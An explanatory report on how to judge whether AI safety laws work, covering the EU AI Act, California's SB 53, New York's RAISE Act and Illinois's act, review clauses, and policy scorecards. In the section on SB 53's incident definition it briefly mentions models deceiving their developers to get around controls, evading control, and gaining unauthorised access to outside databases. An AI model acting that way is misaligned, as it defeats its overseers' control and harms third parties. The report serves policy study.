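# Measuring whether AI safety regulation works

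## What it means for an AI safety law to work

AI safety laws require companies that build or use artificial intelligence to guard against the harm it can do. Governments began passing them for the most capable general-purpose models in 2024, and by late 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted one. These laws set out companies' duties in some detail but include far less on how to tell whether meeting those duties makes AI safer, so regulators and researchers have had to propose their own methods.

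A law's *effectiveness* is the degree to which it achieves what lawmakers intended. *Compliance* is doing what the law requires, which may or may not reduce harm. For example, if a town sets its speed limit at 200 kilometres an hour, nearly every driver will comply, but the roads will be no safer.

### The four laws

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest. It binds companies that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and many of the organisations that use those systems. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for AI in "high-risk" settings such as education and critical infrastructure. General-purpose models have their own rules. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them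 and report serious incidents. The Act's aims, set out in Article 1, are to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, to increase the uptake of trustworthy AI and to support innovation. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since revised that timetable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that no US state law is as broad as the EU's in the models it covers, the risks it names or the harms it counts.

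California's law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. All three state laws call models above that threshold *frontier models*. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a *safety framework*, an account of how they assess and manage severe risks from their models. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and about every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

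Most of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. His press release, quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), said the law "builds public trust". The legislature was more guarded in its own statement of intent. It said it intended to create more transparency, and warned that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

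New York's RAISE Act borrows most of this, often word for word. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and assigns oversight to a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office and pay its running costs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The stated intent is again transparency, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) quotes a further aim, to hold the biggest developers "accountable for their safety and transparency protocols". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

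The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same template and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, describes the audit as a first for a US state AI law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026. Most of it applies from January 2027, and the framework and audit duties apply from January 2028. Unlike the other three laws, it has no findings or purpose clause to state its aim. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports one possible aim, which is to make the state a leader in "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth".

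### From the text of a law to its result

A law achieves its result, if at all, through a chain of steps. Lawmakers write rules and fund a regulator to administer them. The regulator acts on the rules, and companies comply. Compliance changes how companies behave, which lowers the risk, and fewer people are harmed. At each step, an evaluator can observe some quantity as a sign of progress, called an *indicator*. Here is one indicator for each step, using the state laws as the example.

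| Link | A possible indicator | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and resources | Number of technical staff in the office that runs the law | The legislature, from budget papers |
| Regulator activity | Incident reports reviewed and cases opened in a year | The regulator |
| Compliance | Share of large developers whose published framework covers every required topic | Anyone with a web browser |
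| Changed behaviour | Share of new models that developers delayed, restricted or gave extra safeguards after a risk assessment | Developers, or auditors with inside access |
| Lower risk | How often expert testers can get dangerous help from released models on a fixed set of tasks | Testers with the right skills and access |
| Less harm | Deaths, injuries and property damage from incidents involving frontier models | Police, hospitals, insurers and incident databases, each in part |

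Any step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. A well-funded regulator may open no cases. An active regulator may face companies that would rather pay an occasional fine than comply. A company may submit every document on time without changing how it builds models. Or it may change its behaviour in a way that doesn't improve safety, such as training a model to refuse to help with chemistry homework.

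Risk can also shift to models the law doesn't cover. If better safeguards on frontier models lead an attacker to use a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, the regulated developers will look safer even though the public is no better off. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

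The chain ends with *outcomes*, which are changes in the problem itself, such as fewer or less severe harms. Harm might have fallen even without the law, so proving that the law worked requires comparing the outcome with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without it.

### Where on the chain to measure

In *Evaluating Regulatory Performance*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2023) gives the standard advice on this choice. The right indicators depend on policymakers' concerns and the available data, but the best ones "will almost always be those that measure the ultimate problem". For a frontier AI law, those are at the bottom of the table. The advice makes sense because someone who measures only compliance and reports that the law works has assumed every later link in the chain without checking it.

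Metzenbaum (2015), in a discussion draft on measurement in regulation, concludes from the example of wetlands enforcement in Massachusetts that a government that doesn't measure progress toward its objective can spend a great deal of time and money on activities that don't achieve it, or that achieve it far less well than other actions would have. This failure to measure progress seems to be common among regulators. A Mercatus Center paper cites two studies in which regulatory agencies were less likely than other agencies to use outcome-oriented measures of their own performance. One of the studies calls this "evaluative goal ambiguity".

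AI regulators have better excuses than most regulators for measuring early in the chain. The best is that serious incidents may be too rare to show whether a law works. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of an incident above California's threshold is 5% a year without a law and 2.5% with it. Halving the risk of mass casualties would be a major success, but the chance of five years without such an incident would rise only from about 77% to 88%. A clean five-year record would be almost no evidence either way. At these rates, it would take about 115 years without an incident before the record was 20 times as likely with the law as without it.

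Evaluators can see compliance with these laws more easily than harm. Companies post compliance documents on their websites, but evidence of harm is scattered across many places, and the incident reports that companies file with the three states are exempt from public-records requests. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If so, the public will have to rely mostly on the documents that companies publish in the early years.

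An outcome measure that changes only after 50 people have been killed or badly hurt is useless as a warning, however accurately it captures the ultimate problem. Coglianese's advice allows for this, since he says "almost always" and adds a proviso about available data. A reasonable way to apply the advice to frontier AI is to measure as close to the harm as possible while still getting a number that changes from year to year. That suggests using the "lower risk" row of the table and repeatedly testing what a determined person can get a released model to do.

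The state laws give exact figures for the size of a catastrophe, 50 people or $1 billion, but describe its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". An evaluator who wants to report that risk has fallen must therefore find a scale for likelihood elsewhere.

If risk has not fallen, measuring the earlier links in the chain can help show where it broke. An understaffed office needs a different remedy from a badly written duty. Metzenbaum similarly argues for recording how often regulated parties break the rules and the nature of the breaches. But a compliance figure is misleading when an official reports it as a safety figure.

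### A safety framework, followed down the chain

All three state laws centre on the duty to publish a safety framework. A large developer in California, for example, could fully comply with this duty without any change in risk.

SB 53 requires the company's framework to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards applied when a model crosses one, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The state has staff to receive reports and an attorney general who can sue, so the rules and resources exist. An example of regulator activity is someone in the attorney general's office checking the framework on the company's website against the list of topics.

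The document covers all ten topics. Under thresholds, the company writes that it will treat a model as dangerous only if the model can take a complete novice through every stage of building a weapon. Under outside assessors, it says it decides case by case. If the company then does exactly what the document describes, it has complied in full, because the statute lists the topics and leaves the content to the developer. New York's wording is a little more demanding, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, but it sets no minimum threshold or safeguard either.

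The law may not change the company's behaviour, because the company may well have had such a document before the law existed. The California findings acknowledge that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. Their only criticism is that not all of the developers reported consistently and sufficiently. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were modest ones that mirror industry practice, while more demanding bills failed. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, among the bill's supporters. For a company in that position, the law may change the legal status of the document but not how the company trains, tests or releases models. In that case, the risk and expected harm would stay the same, and the compliance indicator in the table would read 100% throughout.

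The compliance rate would stay at 100% even if a developer's safety practices got worse. A developer that wants a looser threshold can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It then complies by meeting the looser threshold.

Publishing a safety framework can do real good, but only indirectly. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so a promise that used to be voluntary now carries a penalty. AEI emphasizes this, arguing that the transparency rules hold developers to their safety commitments. A weak framework may also embarrass its developer, lose it customers, or give a journalist or legislator something to cite. These effects require someone to read the framework, recognize whether its thresholds are weak or strong, and have some influence over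 the company. An evaluation could check each of these conditions, but not by counting published frameworks.

A developer can also break a safety law while lowering risk. For example, it might file its transparency report two weeks late because its staff spent those weeks fixing a dangerous flaw in the model.

### Aims that pull apart

So far "the result" has meant less harm from AI, but the laws have other aims too. SB 53's findings mention protecting consumers, public trust, accountability, competition, telling the government about emerging dangers, and balancing AI's benefits against its risks. They also call for "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York copied many of those findings but left out the ones about balance and smaller companies. The two states impose nearly the same duties, but if the rules turned out to burden small firms, only California would have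 missed one of its stated aims.

The same number can count in a law's favour under one aim and against it under another. Suppose reports of critical safety incidents in California rise from two in one year to twelve in the next. If the aim is to produce evidence, the law is doing well, since the state now learns of incidents it used to miss. If the aim is to prevent catastrophe, the rise is worrying, or it may mean nothing, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported before. If the aim is to protect people's rights, the figure is irrelevant. A hiring system that rejects thousands of applicants because of their ethnicity causes no "critical safety incident" under any of the three state laws. Under the EU's Act, which counts rights violations as harm, such a system is one of the main concerns. A European evaluator who found less discrimination and fewer AI start-ups would have to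 report success on one part of Article 1 and failure on another.

Economists combine mixed results like these by calculating net benefits: all of a rule's good effects minus all of its bad ones, in a single unit, usually money. An essay in The Regulatory Review recommends net benefits as the best general indicator. If the benefits have no price, the evaluator can use cost-effectiveness, the cost of each unit of benefit, such as a life saved. If that fails too, the evaluator can only report separate impacts, such as health or security. Evaluators of AI safety laws will probably have to do this for now, because there is no agreed price for a violated right and nobody can firmly estimate how much a published framework lowers the chance of a catastrophe. They will have to decide which impacts to report, which means choosing between aims.

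Illinois has not defined what it would mean for its AI safety law to work. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report every year on, among other things, "any developments relevant to the purposes of this Act", but the Act does not list any purposes.

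## How governments plan to review their own AI laws

All four laws require a public body to report periodically. The provision that sets up these reports is called a *review clause*. It could settle how to measure a law's success by naming an aim, an indicator for that aim and a value that counts as good enough. None of the four laws has such a clause. The EU came closest when the European Commission, which drafts EU laws and helps enforce them, published indicators with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but these never became part of the law.

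### The EU's review calendar

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to carry out seven reviews. The table summarises the provision's text from the European Commission's online edition, *Article 112*.

| Deadline | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses |
| August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add or widen the areas that the high-risk list covers, whether to change the list of systems with transparency duties, and how to make supervision more effective |
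| August 2028, then every four years | Progress on technical standards for developing general-purpose models with less energy |
| August 2028, then every three years | The impact and effectiveness of voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk |
| August 2028 | Whether the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, has enough powers and resources |
| August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency |
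| August 2031 | Enforcement of the Act |

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to review "impact and effectiveness" only for voluntary codes, so its clearest demand for evidence of results doesn't apply to the binding rules. The 2029 review should also assess the impact and effectiveness of the binding rules, but Article 112 doesn't specify what the Commission should measure.

Article 112 lists four matters that need specific attention in the four-yearly reports on supervision, which start in 2028: the resources of the national authorities, the penalties those authorities have imposed, the technical standards adopted so far, and the number of companies that have entered the market, including how many are small or medium-sized. An evaluator could quantify all four. The first three concern early steps in putting the law into effect, and the fourth relates to the Act's aim of supporting innovation.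 None of them would show whether companies had made their systems safer or whether fewer people had come to harm.

The list may also be attached to the wrong report. In the 2021 proposal, a shorter version applied to the "reports referred to in paragraph 2", which were the evaluations of the whole law. Legislators later inserted a new paragraph 2 about supervision and moved the evaluation of the whole law to paragraph 3, but the list still refers to paragraph 2. This looks like a renumbering mistake. Read literally, the law sets no list for the 2029 review, the most important in the calendar, although the Commission is free to cover the same matters in it.

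When the Commission proposes amendments, Article 112 requires it to take into account the effect of AI systems on health, safety and fundamental rights. National authorities must send it information when it asks. But the article doesn't oblige anyone to measure those effects or to collect the same figures each year.

### What the Commission's guidance asks for

The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) gives Commission staff detailed instructions on how to monitor a law. This current edition came out after the AI Act passed, and it doesn't bind the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which amend the Commission's drafts. It is still a fair standard for judging the reviews that the Commission itself will carry out.

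The toolbox sorts what can be measured into four levels. *Inputs* are money and staff. *Outputs* are the immediate, countable products of a law. *Results* are its direct effects on those it addresses, and *impacts* are its wider, long-term effects on society. For the AI Act, an output might be an inspection of a company that sells hiring software. The result might be that the company corrects a bias in its software, and the impact might be that employers reject fewer people because of their ethnicity. Outputs are quick to measure and mostly reflect the law itself, while impacts take years to appear and have many other causes. The toolbox still advises staff to choose indicators of outputs, results and impacts for every objective of a law.

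According to the toolbox, a good indicator is relevant to the objective, accepted by those responsible for it, credible to non-experts, easy to monitor and robust against manipulation. It should also have a baseline (starting value) and a target, and changes in it should be attributable to the law.

The number of companies entering the market, the only explicit count in Article 112, meets some of these criteria because it is cheap to collect and easy to understand. It does badly on attribution, because the number of AI companies would probably have grown under almost any law. It also has no baseline or target, so if the Commission reports in 2028 that 3,000 companies have entered the market, readers won't know whether that is a good result. Penalties are even harder to interpret, since a year of heavy fines could mean that enforcement is strong or that lawbreaking is common.

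Leaving indicators out of a law can make it harder to evaluate, because, as the toolbox warns in a footnote, information may be very hard to obtain if no legal obligation covers it. Article 112 contains nothing similar to the toolbox's model clause for laws that need regular data, which requires national governments to monitor a named list of indicators and send in the figures on a fixed schedule.

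Timing is also a problem. The Commission's rule of thumb is that an evaluation needs data on at least three to four years of a law's application. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied for exactly three years by August 2029, leaving no time to analyse the data or write the report. The Commission then proposed to let those rules start as late as December 2027. If they start then, the 2029 evaluation will have at most 20 months of data. The bans will have a longer record, but the rules for enforcing them began to apply only in August 2026.

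### The indicators of 2021

The European Commission once planned to count serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study that accompanied its proposal, lists "provisional and non-exhaustive" indicators for each objective, and this count was the one for safety and fundamental rights. National authorities would collect it twice a year for each field in which AI is used, such as recruitment, and calculate it in absolute terms, as a share of the AI applications in use, and as a share of the citizens concerned.

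These three calculations can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose organisations in the EU use 10,000 high-risk systems in one year and have 40 serious incidents with them. Three years later they use 30,000 systems and have 60 incidents. The number of incidents has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from four per thousand systems to two. If, in one of the later incidents, a faulty welfare algorithm wrongly cuts off 50,000 people's benefits, the share of citizens harmed may still have risen steeply. An official who could choose which figure to publish could report success or failure from the same events. Publishing all three would make that harder.

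The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) includes the incident indicator, with all three calculations, but only in the budget statement at the end. The draft law's review clause singled out only the resources of national authorities and the penalties they imposed. The final law's review clause, Article 112, does not include the indicator either. The Commission could bring the idea back, since according to its toolbox it needs no new power to set up a monitoring programme. However, it would normally need a legal obligation to make national authorities supply the figures regularly.

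The 2021 indicators also had faults. The Commission chose to measure progress towards better governance and enforcement by the number of AI systems recalled or withdrawn from the market, with lower numbers counted as better. A regulator that never ordered a recall would therefore have had a perfect score. The incident count has a similar weakness, because it rises when companies report more honestly. The table also gives no baselines or targets. The closest the text comes to a target is its description of success as "the absence of violations of fundamental rights" and of AI incidents that physically harm people. Missing a target of zero can show that a law has fallen short, but not whether it prevented nine-tenths of the harm or none.

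Some of the other indicators were easier to use, including total AI investment, the share of companies using AI and public trust in AI. The Commission had already surveyed AI use in 2020 to set a baseline, so it was better prepared to measure the spread of AI than the harm from it.

### The first yearly review

The European Commission published the first of the yearly reviews, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May 2026. The Commission considered whether the EU should change its list of banned practices or its list of high-risk uses.

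The Commission applied a different legal test to each list. The Act contains no test for new bans, so the Commission inferred one from the purpose of the existing bans. A practice qualifies if it undermines EU values or fundamental rights and neither the existing bans nor other EU laws address it. Parliament and the Council would then have to amend the Act to add the ban. For high-risk uses, the Act requires that a new use belong to one of eight areas, such as education or law enforcement, and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission can add such a use on its own authority. It can also remove a use if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection.

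The high-risk test compares the risk of a proposed use with the risk of uses already on the list, so the Commission can apply it without knowing how often any listed system harms someone. If the original list included fairly harmless uses, the test would allow more of them.

The Commission drew on three kinds of evidence, the first being the views of national governments. Most governments that took part saw no need to change either list. They said they had too little experience of the rules to judge, because the bans were new and the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

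A public consultation in June and July 2025 received 547 responses, 409 from organisations and 138 from individuals. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list. The European Commission reported that "a significant number" considered the existing bans sufficient, but according to a footnote, that group includes everyone who didn't comment on the question. Many people may have skipped it because the consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules. The responses are a useful source of suggestions, but they don't show how many people are content with the lists.

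The third source was a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The database uses software to gather reports of harm and near-harm from public sources around the world, mostly news media. The Commission sorted all 3,791 incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025 into six categories. The rough numbers in the table are the Commission's approximate share for each category multiplied by 3,791.

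| Category | Share, according to the Commission | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright | Almost half | Just under 1,900 |
| AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles | About 10% | 380 |
| Missing transparency, such as deepfakes without a watermark | "Part" | Not given |
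| Hypothetical risks that had not caused harm | "Some" | Not given |
| Possibly banned practices, or similar to them | About two-thirds of 30% | 760 |
| Possibly high-risk uses | About one-third of 30% | 380 |

The Commission examined only the last two categories in detail, to see whether the Act already covered the incidents. It said the database's summaries were often too short for it to classify an incident accurately, so it used phrases such as "substantial part" and "small part" instead of precise proportions. Existing bans appeared to cover "part" of the roughly 760 incidents in the banned category. "Some" were impossible to classify, and "a considerable number" involved practices that might deserve a ban but weren't clearly covered by one.

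This caution is reasonable given the source, but it makes the review hard to compare with later ones. A reader can't tell whether there were 50 uncovered incidents or 500, so if next year's review also finds "a considerable number", nobody will know whether the gap has grown or shrunk. The Commission could have provided a baseline by publishing a range for each category and counting the unclassifiable incidents separately.

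The review did identify one gap in the bans. AI systems can generate sexual abuse material depicting children, and sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. The Commission concluded that neither the ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques nor the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies, because these systems don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. It called the gap "potential" and said it would analyse it further.

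It listed several other matters for monitoring, including AI companions and mental-health chatbots, addictive design, financial scams, debt collection and political disinformation. It didn't state how much evidence would justify adding any of them to the law.

### Why the review can't show the Act's effects

In its review, the Commission asked whether some provision of the Act applied to each incident, and if one did, it generally considered the problem addressed. For example, it expected the Act to mitigate the incidents with medical devices and vehicles once the relevant rules came into force. That prediction may turn out to be right, but coverage alone doesn't show that the rules work, because a law could cover every incident in the database without preventing any of them.

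The dates also rule out any finding about the Act's effects, so even a large fall in incidents would not have shown that it worked. The bans began to apply on February 2, 2025, after 13 of the 17 months covered by the data. During the other four months, the provisions for enforcing the bans did not apply. Many of the incidents also happened outside Europe, where the Act may have no influence.

In at least one case, lack of experience with the rules counted against making them stricter. The Act bans AI systems that claim to recognise emotions at work and in schools, with some exceptions, and treats them as high-risk elsewhere. Several respondents wanted the ban extended to other sensitive settings, such as migration. The European Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of empirical evidence that high-risk status fails to protect people's rights. But the high-risk rules had not yet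 applied to any system, so there could be no evidence either way.

The Commission acknowledged most of these limits. It said the short time since the Act took effect had constrained its assessment, and it postponed a more substantive evaluation until the rules have been in use for longer. In the Commission's toolbox, this kind of document is a *review report*, which covers specific provisions within three years of a law's adoption or implementation. According to the toolbox, staff should not confuse such a report with an evaluation, and when data are scarce, it can explain what has happened but not why.

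The next yearly assessment is due in 2026. The Commission plans to coordinate monitoring by national and EU authorities before then, so it could stop relying on news reports. To learn anything about the rules' effects, it would need to count incidents in Europe separately, keep the same categories from year to year and record which rules were in force when each incident happened.

### The framework that Britain promised

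The British government made a more ambitious promise in its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. It planned to have existing regulators apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own sectors, without a new law. A central government team would monitor whether the arrangement worked. Within about a year, the government intended to consult on a monitoring framework with metrics, data sources and any thresholds that would trigger further intervention. A first evaluation report would follow.

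The thresholds were the most valuable part of the plan. Neither Article 112 nor the American state laws require anyone to decide in advance what evidence would be bad enough to justify changing the approach. With a threshold, a government has to act on poor results or explain publicly why it won't. But the government that made the promise had not published the framework or the evaluation report when it lost the July 2024 general election. Because the promise was in a policy paper, the next government had no legal duty to keep it. Article 112 is weaker, but it doesn't lapse when the government changes.

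### What the American states must report

California's SB 53 requires three yearly reports or reviews to begin by January 1, 2027, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents, and the attorney general will publish summaries of whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology will review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

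The review of definitions could matter a great deal, because the law won't cover dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 operations unless someone changes the threshold. The department can't change it; according to the California State Assembly analysis, it may only offer guidance to the legislature. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, criticises SB 53 for lacking "updateability". ARI wants a federal law that lets agencies start a formal process to set standards and then enforce them. Regulators could then act on an unfavourable report without waiting for new legislation, but unelected officials would also have more say over what companies must do.

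New York's reports begin a year later, on January 1, 2028. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, the new oversight office must send a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders. Each report must include anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed, any recommended changes to the law, "any developments relevant to the purposes of this article", and any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The last item is the most promising, since the office could use it to publish test results or compare companies' safety practices. But the office decides what is relevant, so it could also publish very little.

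Illinois has until 2029 to produce its first report, and that is also the year of the EU's first full evaluation.

These state reports may contain few details. California's incident form need only record the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. After officials anonymise and combine a few forms, the public might learn that there were three incidents in a year and two involved internal use. Because the underlying reports are exempt from public-records requests, nobody outside government could check the summary. The New York office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

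The New York office doesn't have to compare one year with another, relate the number of incidents to the number of models in use, or judge whether the law has achieved its stated aim of increasing transparency.

### A law meant to produce evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that one purpose of SB 53 is to find out what later laws should do. It may therefore be unfair to judge the law by whether it has already made AI safer. Policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is a way to act and learn at the same time. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government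 checks what they say.

This account fits the law's history. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state legislature cites in its findings, based its principles on "trust but verify". A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) presented the bill as an answer to the same dilemma and drew on an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The legislature itself wrote of "building a robust and transparent evidence environment".

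An aim of this kind needs its own measure of success. Evidence is valuable to a legislature when it could change a decision. Suppose legislators are considering a safeguard that costs $1 billion and would fully prevent a certain harm. They think there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case going without the safeguard would cost $4 billion. Without more evidence, they should decline it, because the expected loss of $0.8 billion is less than the cost of the safeguard. If company reports could show for certain whether the danger is real, legislators would buy the safeguard only if it was, at an expected cost of 20% of $1 billion, or $0.2 billion. The reports would be worth the difference between $0.8 billion and $0.2 billion, which is $0.6 billion. They would be worth nothing if they arrived after the harm, or if legislators would have made the same choice anyway.

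On this view, the number of reports the state receives is a poor measure of success. An evaluator could instead count how many serious incidents officials first heard about through the law and how many they had already read about in the news. It would also be a good sign if legislators changed the law, or decided not to, and could cite something they had learned from the reports as a reason. By this measure, SB 53 could succeed in a year when harm from AI rose. It could even succeed by showing that the risks were smaller than legislators had feared and that the state should relax its rules.

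The California State Assembly analysis notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for disclosures. Two developers could therefore test for the same danger in different ways and publish summaries that nobody can compare, leaving officials unable to tell whether one company's models were safer than the other's or whether either company's had improved.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Singer and colleagues give examples of risks that have become real in the past year, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from what the law defines as a catastrophic risk. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving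 its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's database and did $10 million of damage, but hurt nobody, would normally fall outside the definition. California's yearly report could therefore leave out the events legislators would learn most from.

Singer and colleagues accept that the state will need to receive enough information about serious incidents, and they think it will also need to get better at testing and assessing models. They are close to the subject, as one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. Their emphasis on early choices is still persuasive, because the office has yet to decide how to sort the incident reports it receives and how much of them to pass on. Those decisions will affect what the legislature can learn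 from the law.

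## Grading AI laws by what they say on paper

Researchers can grade the text of an AI law on the day it passes, while official reviews will take years to gather evidence of results. To grade a law, they use a *policy scorecard*, which lists the features a good law should have and awards points for each one found in the text. This is quick and needs no cooperation from companies or regulators. A scorecard can show whether a law gives a regulator the power to investigate, but not whether the regulator uses it.

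### How to build a scorecard

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) describe the method in detail in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They designed their scorecard to compare China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

The evaluator first chooses which documents to grade. Prabhakar and colleagues grade a country's whole "portfolio" of laws, strategies, budgets and official guidance as it stood on a stated date, because the best-known law may be only a small part of what a government does. The evaluator lists every document before scoring any, so that nobody can add a favourable one later to raise a poor grade.

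The choice of which laws to include can determine the result. By default, the portfolio excludes laws made below the national level, so a grade for the United States would not reflect the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The evaluator then works through five categories, which Prabhakar and colleagues divide into 25 criteria and 79 sub-criteria.

| Category | Criteria | Sub-criteria | Example of what evaluators look for |
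|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk governance and safety | 5 | 16 | A way for people to override an AI system or shut it down |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | 6 | 18 | An oversight body with enough money and expertise |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | 5 | 19 | Rules for retiring old systems |
| User rights, protection and agency | 4 | 11 | Ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | 5 | 15 | Retraining for workers |

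Each sub-criterion gets a score from 1 to 5, and a written *anchor* describes what each score means. In general, a 1 means the evaluator searched and found nothing, and a 2 means the documents mention the issue without committing anyone to act. A 3 is for a concrete but incomplete provision, a 4 for a clear one, and a 5 for one that also covers details such as who is responsible and what procedure they must follow. The evaluator picks the highest anchor that the evidence fully supports, cites the provision and writes a short reason. If the evaluator can't find or reliably translate the documents, the entry is "not scorable" rather than 1, since they may contain a provision the evaluator couldn't read.

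In the second category, "Effectiveness and Feasibility", Prabhakar and colleagues define effectiveness as "design and implementation readiness before an outcome is observed". A law could therefore get full marks in this category on the day it passed, even if it never prevented any harm.

### Scoring one provision

Sub-criterion 8.4 scores legal force. A strategy paper with no legal obligations gets a 1, and voluntary guidance gets a 2. A rule with limited reach, such as one that binds only government suppliers, gets a 3. A binding regulation with legal consequences gets a 4, and a broad statute with strong enforcement powers and penalties gets a 5.

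The evaluator gives Singapore a 2 because its Model AI Governance Framework is official guidance that organisations may ignore without penalty. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both get a 5. These scores assume that the portfolio contains only documents specifically about AI. Singapore also has a binding data protection law that applies to AI systems, so a wider portfolio might raise its score.

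Japan would be harder to score. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but it sets no fines or criminal penalties for companies. The government can request information, issue guidance and publicly name those who don't comply. One evaluator might treat public naming as a legal consequence and give the Act a 4, while another might give it a 3 or less. Their scores could differ because the top anchors combine legal status with enforcement, which Prabhakar and colleagues themselves describe as different features.

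The scores for Singapore, the EU and South Korea are the only ones published. The scorecard has no country totals or ranking, so it can't be cited to show that one country regulates AI better than another. The paper's main finding is that the eight governments rely on such different mixes of documents that comparing one law from each would mislead. The EU and South Korea build their approaches around broad statutes, Britain asks existing regulators to apply common principles, and China spreads its rules across laws on online platforms, content, cybersecurity and data.

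### Other ways to compare countries

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) is a taxonomy that sorts laws into types without grading them. The researchers considered only binding documents, on the grounds that people who mistake voluntary guidance for regulation may believe they are better protected than they are. They compared five such documents on eleven features, including sanctions, enforcement and whether the rules apply before or after a system is released.

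Legislators can use the taxonomy to see which options other governments chose, but such comparisons quickly go out of date. By the time the taxonomy came out, President Trump had revoked the American executive order it covered and Canada's bill had stalled.

*The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026) measures a country's policies and capacity more broadly. It combines 28 indicators to track how far OECD member countries have implemented the organization's recommendations on AI, which include investing in research and preparing workers. The OECD says the index is not meant to rank countries or to be an absolute measure of implementation.

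The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* ranks 135 countries. Government policy makes up 60% of a country's score, the work of civil society groups 10%, and wider conditions such as the rule of law 30%. According to its methodology, the index doesn't directly assess whether policies achieve their objectives.

| Tool | What a legislator can learn from it | What a legislator can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
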